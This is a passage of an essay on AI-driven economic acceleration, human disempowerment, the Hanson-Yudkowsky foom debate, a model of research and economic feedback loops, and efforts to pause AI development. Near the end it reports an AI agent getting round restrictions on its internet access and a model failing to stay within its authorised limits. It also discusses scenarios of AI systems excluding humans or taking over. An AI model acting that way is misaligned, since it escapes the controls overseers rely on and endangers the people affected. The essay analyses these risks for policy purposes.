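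Using one institution to control another carries risks. Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would make people more dependent on the state while the state became less dependent on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence elections and public opinion. Proposed remedies include measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human approval for some of them, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. But if only one country adopted strict limits, it might fall behind the others, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

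### Would people really lose their say?

Political rights can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them. Most pensioners no longer work, but democratic governments treat them well because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it discovered oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. However, pensioners live among relatives and workers whom the state still needs, and Norway's government still depends on human officials and soldiers. Full automation would also remove these protections.

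Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive because people who aren't needed for production might still be able to cause destruction. They mention biological weapons, though they hope a less dangerous form of power would be enough. A researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in a comment on their essay that such weapons threaten people much more than machines. A state that feared its citizens would also have reason to control them more tightly. The reply is convincing, and a political system that relied on threats of mass murder would be a poor way to protect people.

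The same commenter doubts that today's shareholders would keep their wealth, since AI systems would understand new kinds of capital better than people do. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the AI researcher Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats did not generally starve, however, and a smaller share of a much larger economy could still make people rich if the law continued to protect their property.

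*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that several gradual scenarios assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That is far from certain, because millions of people who had lost their jobs might vote to restrict AI while their votes still counted, or unrest might disrupt the supply of chips and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition between countries discourages such restrictions. Their argument explains the incentives people would face much better than it predicts how people would respond.

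### Evidence and warnings in 2026

Little of this is visible in employment figures so far. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Young workers might be the first to suffer because a firm can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. The gap had widened since the researchers' earlier study, but this kind of comparison can't easily rule out other causes, such as a slump in technology hiring, and doesn't show what will happen to experienced workers.

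In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, reported in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), half expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who has long doubted that the technology will raise productivity much, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would probably displace 10 per cent of jobs within a decade.

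On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, published a joint statement, "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Korinek, one of the organisers, told Lichtenberg (2026) that economists were "driving in the fog". The statement is evidence of how seriously the signatories took the possibility, but it didn't commit them to a forecast for wages or jobs.

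The signatories quoted in the MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) called for institutions that would steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". This aim is partly supported by Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages keep rising as long as enough work remains for people. Trammell and Patel consider it hopeless as a permanent solution, because if a machine that can replace a worker can be built, ever-rising wages will eventually make it profitable to build one.

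## Can either process run without the other, and can people slow them?

A government that wanted to steer AI would have to watch a single company if that company's research could keep accelerating on its own. If growth instead spread through trade among thousands of firms, there might be no single place to intervene. In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length about which was more likely.

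### One project or a whole economy?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records an argument that Hanson and Yudkowsky held mostly on the blog Overcoming Bias and continued in a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. Both expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously. Yudkowsky expected a "foom", in which a single system would improve itself until it was far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected many systems, and the firms that owned them, to accelerate together by trading with one another.

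In *Hard Takeoff* (2008) and the posts that followed it, Yudkowsky argued that improvements are hard to share. AI programs at the time had so little in common that programmers could rarely transfer what one had learned to another. Even two copies of the same program might form different concepts of the first apple they saw. But a system could apply an improvement to its own code at once, and the better code would help it find the next improvement, so the gains would compound inside that system. He also doubted that a crowd of narrow AI programs could match people, because a skill such as biological research draws on many general abilities, and a system with those abilities could learn other jobs too.

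Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many incompatible forms and then settle on a few standards. Once developers shared standards, each could build on the others' work, and a loner who started from scratch would fall behind. He also distinguished a mind's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many smaller pieces of knowledge and skill. If progress comes mostly from accumulating content, and firms can buy or copy content, one project can hardly get far ahead of the rest. It would need a long run of brilliant insights to do so through design alone. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. Hanson thought that a system able to take over the world would have to be roughly ten billion times as capable as one person, which takes about 33 doublings.

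*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written when GPT-4 was new, reviews their predictions and puts Hanson slightly ahead. By then, most leading systems used the same architecture, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with text, images and speech. Developers can also combine two versions of some models by averaging the numbers inside them. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, but progress has depended on vast amounts of computing power. Hanson was wrong to think well of Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a database by hand, which Yudkowsky dismissed. He was also wrong that copies of human brains were slightly more likely to arrive before AI than after it.

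That score covers only a period in which people did nearly all the research, and it also reflects how openly they shared it. Google published the transformer in 2017, for example, and its rivals were free to copy it. If companies keep their best research systems to themselves, as most of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected, secrecy could preserve a lead even though the technology would be easy to share. As of early 2026, secrecy had not given any American company a clear lead, and the top companies were still within about two months of one another.

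Yudkowsky also argued that even if AI systems passed every improvement on to one another, people couldn't install it in their own brains. The success of shared standards doesn't rebut this argument. He compared humans in such an economy to a country that nobody can invest in. Hanson answered that AI systems would need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to weaken those rights by robbing people. Yudkowsky thought that AI systems could easily agree to exclude people, who would be slow, defenceless and of no use to them. Many societies have protected property among the powerful while taking it from everyone else, so Hanson's argument here is much weaker than his argument about sharing.

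Yudkowsky's mistake about computing power matters most to whether research can run away without markets. Frontier research needs data centres, and whoever does it has to keep finding the money for them, whereas a system that could outthink humanity from a desktop would need neither investors nor customers.

### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues include both research and money in one model. Better AI improves software, which makes AI better still. It also raises economic output, which pays for more hardware and data. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration can be written as

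ac/β + yh + yce/β > 1

The first term represents the core research loop, where a is the percentage by which software progress speeds up when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable, and c is the percentage by which capability rises when software becomes 1 per cent more efficient. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's equation.

The other two terms represent economic loops, and both depend on y, the percentage rise in output when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable. In the indirect loop, output funds training hardware and data, and 1 per cent more of both raises capability by h per cent. In the direct loop, output funds computing power for research, used to run either experiments or artificial researchers. Increasing that computing power by 1 per cent speeds up software progress by e per cent.

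The two columns below show how the loops combine when a and e are both 0.6, h is 1, and c equals β. They differ only in how strongly output responds to better AI.

| Loop | Strength if y = 0.2 | Strength if y = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Core research: better AI improves software | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Indirect economic: output pays for training hardware and data | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Direct economic: output pays for research computing | 0.12 | 0.18 |
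| Total | 0.92 | 1.08 |

The total is the further gain in capability that a 1 per cent gain eventually produces. With a total of 0.92, the first 1 per cent leads to another 0.92 per cent, which leads to about 0.85 per cent, and so on, until the gains run out at a sum of 12.5 per cent. With a total of 1.08, each gain is larger than the one before, so progress keeps accelerating. The shift from fading to accelerating progress comes when y reaches 0.25. Neither the research loop nor the two economic loops could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they can. Davidson and colleagues likewise found that growth becomes explosive if the research and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

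These numbers are only an illustration, although 0.6 is close to the strength of the core loop in Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration. They found a gain of 9 per cent per point, compared with the 15 per cent required. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

Much less is known about y. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. If they are right and AI capability keeps growing quickly, y is tiny for the economy as a whole, and the economic loops add almost nothing for now.

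The condition also assumes that hardware and data eventually grow in proportion to output. They may not if the owners spend the extra income on something else, or if chip factories can't expand. And the condition doesn't show how quickly an acceleration would happen. Better software takes effect much sooner than a new chip factory, so two economies with the same total could accelerate at very different speeds.

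### Research without growth, and growth without research

If y is zero, only the core loop remains, and it must exceed 1 on its own. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a narrow acceleration. They distinguish the capabilities that improve AI research from the broader ones that raise economic output. AI might become excellent at making software more efficient, where a program can check each result, but improve much less at running a hospital or negotiating a contract.

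Software progress could then accelerate while growth in broad capability slows. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency makes the next round of software progress 15 per cent faster but makes efficiency gains 19 per cent less useful for broader work. With each doubling, the growth rate of broad capability is then multiplied by 1.15 × 0.81, or about 0.93, which is a fall of 7 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably include mathematics and much of programming as well as AI research, since answers in those fields are also easy to check. It might not stay narrow, because an AI system optimizing only its benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with the messier jobs too.

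Even a narrow acceleration would still involve markets. The core loop can speed up without more hardware, but somebody has to pay for the existing chips, the electricity and the staff. If a company's research sped up but its sales didn't grow, it would depend on patient investors or a government for money.

Investment can also raise capability without AI researchers. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and a fourfold increase adds about 9 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index even if nobody improves the software. Progress driven by spending doesn't necessarily accelerate, however. For the indirect economic loop to accelerate progress on its own, yh would have to exceed 1. In the example above, a 1 per cent gain in capability would have to raise output by more than 1 per cent.

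Several measurements would help tell these cases apart.

| Measurement | Research alone is accelerating | Investment alone is raising capability | The loops reinforce each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress on fixed hardware | Speeds up | Does not speed up | Speeds up, but not for long without new hardware |
| Work that is hard to check automatically | May lag far behind programming | Improves as models get larger | Improves and brings in revenue |
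| Output outside the AI industry | Barely changes | Rises only if firms find uses for larger models | Rises and pays for more hardware |
| Effect of a halt in hardware growth | Progress keeps accelerating | Most progress stops | Acceleration fades |

A halt in hardware growth would be the best test of whether one process can run without the other. A company could run a small version by freezing one research team's computing budget while still giving the team each new AI model. National output is a poorer guide. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that chatbots are worth considerably more to their users than companies earn from them. AI can therefore be valuable without producing much revenue, though value that users don't pay for can't fund more chips.

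### The economic loop inside one company

The economic loop is much easier to see in company accounts than in national statistics. Cunningham and colleagues point out that y can also stand for how much one firm's revenue responds to better AI. A firm may be able to buy far more chips without driving up their price, so it can grow quickly while the wider economy hardly changes.

OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters had reported in August, from a single source, that Anthropic's was above $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Neither figure is audited, and annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year. Spending on hardware is larger. According to Tom's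 Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned after their first-quarter results to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 per cent from 2025 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*), though not all of that is for AI.

A rough calculation gives an upper limit for the strength of the indirect loop at a typical leading company. Cunningham and colleagues put revenue growth at about threefold a year, and Epoch AI's September 2026 figures show the best score on its index rising by about 14 points a year. If better AI caused all the growth in revenue, each point raised revenue by about 8 per cent. A company that doubled its revenue and used the money to double its training compute would gain about 4.5 points. Those points would raise revenue by a further 42 per cent, or about half a doubling, so the upper limit is about 0.5.

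Added to a core loop of 0.6, that would already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But Epoch's index has risen at a fairly steady pace since late 2024, so at least one of the two numbers is probably too high, more likely the revenue figure. Much of the revenue growth must have come from customers finding uses for models that already existed. A company can also grow by taking customers from a rival, without the industry as a whole growing. And when every company tries to double its computing at once, chips become scarcer and more expensive.

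Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets come largely from investors, who pay for what they expect AI to earn, rather than from current revenue. This can speed up the loop, because a promising result may attract billions before anyone has sold a product based on it. Axios reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that wants to build self-improving AI, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Jeff Dean, until recently Google's chief scientist, is co-founding another, Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system on its own AI architectures first. Investors are therefore already funding the research loop in the hope that it will close. If they lost confidence, progress would slow sooner than one would expect from revenue alone.

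Spending also can't grow this fast indefinitely. At 77 per cent a year, the four companies' investment would pass today's US GDP, about $30 trillion, in 2033. Long before that, AI would have to make the economy much larger or hardware spending would have to slow. Cunningham and colleagues call the second possibility running "out of GDP". The research loop could continue without new hardware if it were strong enough by then; otherwise, software progress would slow along with the spending.

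### Is the future already written?

Land argues that competition, rather than anyone's intentions, determines where technology goes. Mechanize, the company that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett helped found to automate ordinary work, reached a similar conclusion in its 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*. Inventions tend to appear soon after the earlier inventions they depend on, often in several places at once. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent paperwork for the telephone on the same day. Mechanize infers that somebody will build AI that can fully replace workers, because it will be so useful, and that anyone who refuses to build it leaves others to do so.

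Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is essential, but much weaker evidence that societies can't decide how quickly to adopt an invention, or under what rules. If Andreessen is right about nuclear reactors, politics held back a useful technology for decades. But countries without reactors could burn coal and gas instead, and there may be no comparable substitute for AI that does most of the work in an economy or an army. It is less clear whether anyone will hold back a technology when rivals are close behind and the rewards are enormous.

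Events in 2026 provide some evidence on whether people can slow either process, and the first of it is discouraging. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leading companies were close together, so the new policy largely ruled out a pause at the time.

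Yet companies did pause after things went wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

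These decisions refute the strongest version of the inevitability claim, that competition leaves companies no choice, but they don't show that companies can hold back for long. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted the delayed training run. Google announced its new Gemini model on 30 September, two days after the news that OpenAI had shelved its own. Each pause also followed an embarrassing failure, and a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product, so caution was partly in the companies' commercial interest. No company has yet given up a profitable model that followed instructions and was dangerous only because of its capabilities.

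A company that pauses also loses more progress as research speeds up. If it leads by two months, a two-week pause loses it about a quarter of its lead. Once AI has made research ten times as fast, it would lose about 20 weeks of progress at the old pace by pausing for the same two weeks. The commercial pressure to continue would be greatest when people had the least time to check what their systems were doing.

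### Slowing down together

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, tried to address this pressure. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, while Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

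Altman's promise shows that one company's commitment can make it easier for another to follow. But accepting evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with giving up months of progress, and Anthropic made no commitment to carry out that part of the plan alone. It had good reason not to, because if one company stopped and the others continued, the world would reach the same capabilities slightly later, with a less cautious company in front. This is Mechanize's argument on a smaller scale, and it holds as long as each company expects the others to continue. A company that believes the outcome is inevitable has a strong reason to race, and if all the companies believe it, they will help bring that outcome about.

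Governments could change those expectations by binding every company at once, but the American government declined to. In late September President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. These talks might eventually lead to limits, but neither side had accepted any.

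Local politics has had a more direct effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that opposition from residents led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over three years. That is less than an eighth of what four companies planned to invest in 2026 alone, and developers can often build somewhere else. But residents who dislike noise and higher electricity bills have stopped some projects, which suggests that the process is not beyond political control. Cunningham and colleagues add that even small obstacles to using AI could slow revenue growth, and therefore hardware growth.

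Chan and colleagues recommend preparing stronger measures in advance, because an intelligence explosion could happen too fast for normal lawmaking. Governments could limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period, or require adequate safeguards before development continues. They could also work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular research jobs without switching off everything else. Rival countries would need ways to check that each was keeping its promises.

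The dependence on computing power makes such measures more practical than they looked in 2008. Hanson pointed out that if an intelligence explosion took two years and other people noticed it after one, they would have a year to stop it. Yudkowsky replied that organisations had kept secrets for that long before. A project on a desktop computer might easily stay secret, but a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is much harder to hide. The work done inside is easier to conceal, so Chan and colleagues want companies to report how far they have automated their research.

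This advantage shrinks as software improves. If efficiency triples every year, a developer needs only about 1/240 of the computing power to reach the same capability after five years. A legal limit based on the size of a training run would have to fall just as fast to keep covering equally capable systems. Controls on hardware can therefore delay progress at the frontier, but they can't permanently prevent developers from reaching a given capability.

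Markets could provide some restraint. Hanson suggested in 2008 that developers should have to show they could pay for any harm their systems caused, perhaps by buying insurance. Insurers would then test the systems and slow development where they saw danger. He also thought that developers who feared losing the race could exchange shares, so that each would profit if another won. This would give them less reason to hurry, though it would also concentrate power among the companies involved. Insurance works less well for the worst cases, since no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the economy it depends on.

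Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system of public controls could let a government slow research everywhere except at a company it favours. In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, the American government does something close to this when it gives most of the competitors' hardware to OpenBrain. A government with this power would decide which company wins, so a pause would need outside checks on the government as well as on the companies.
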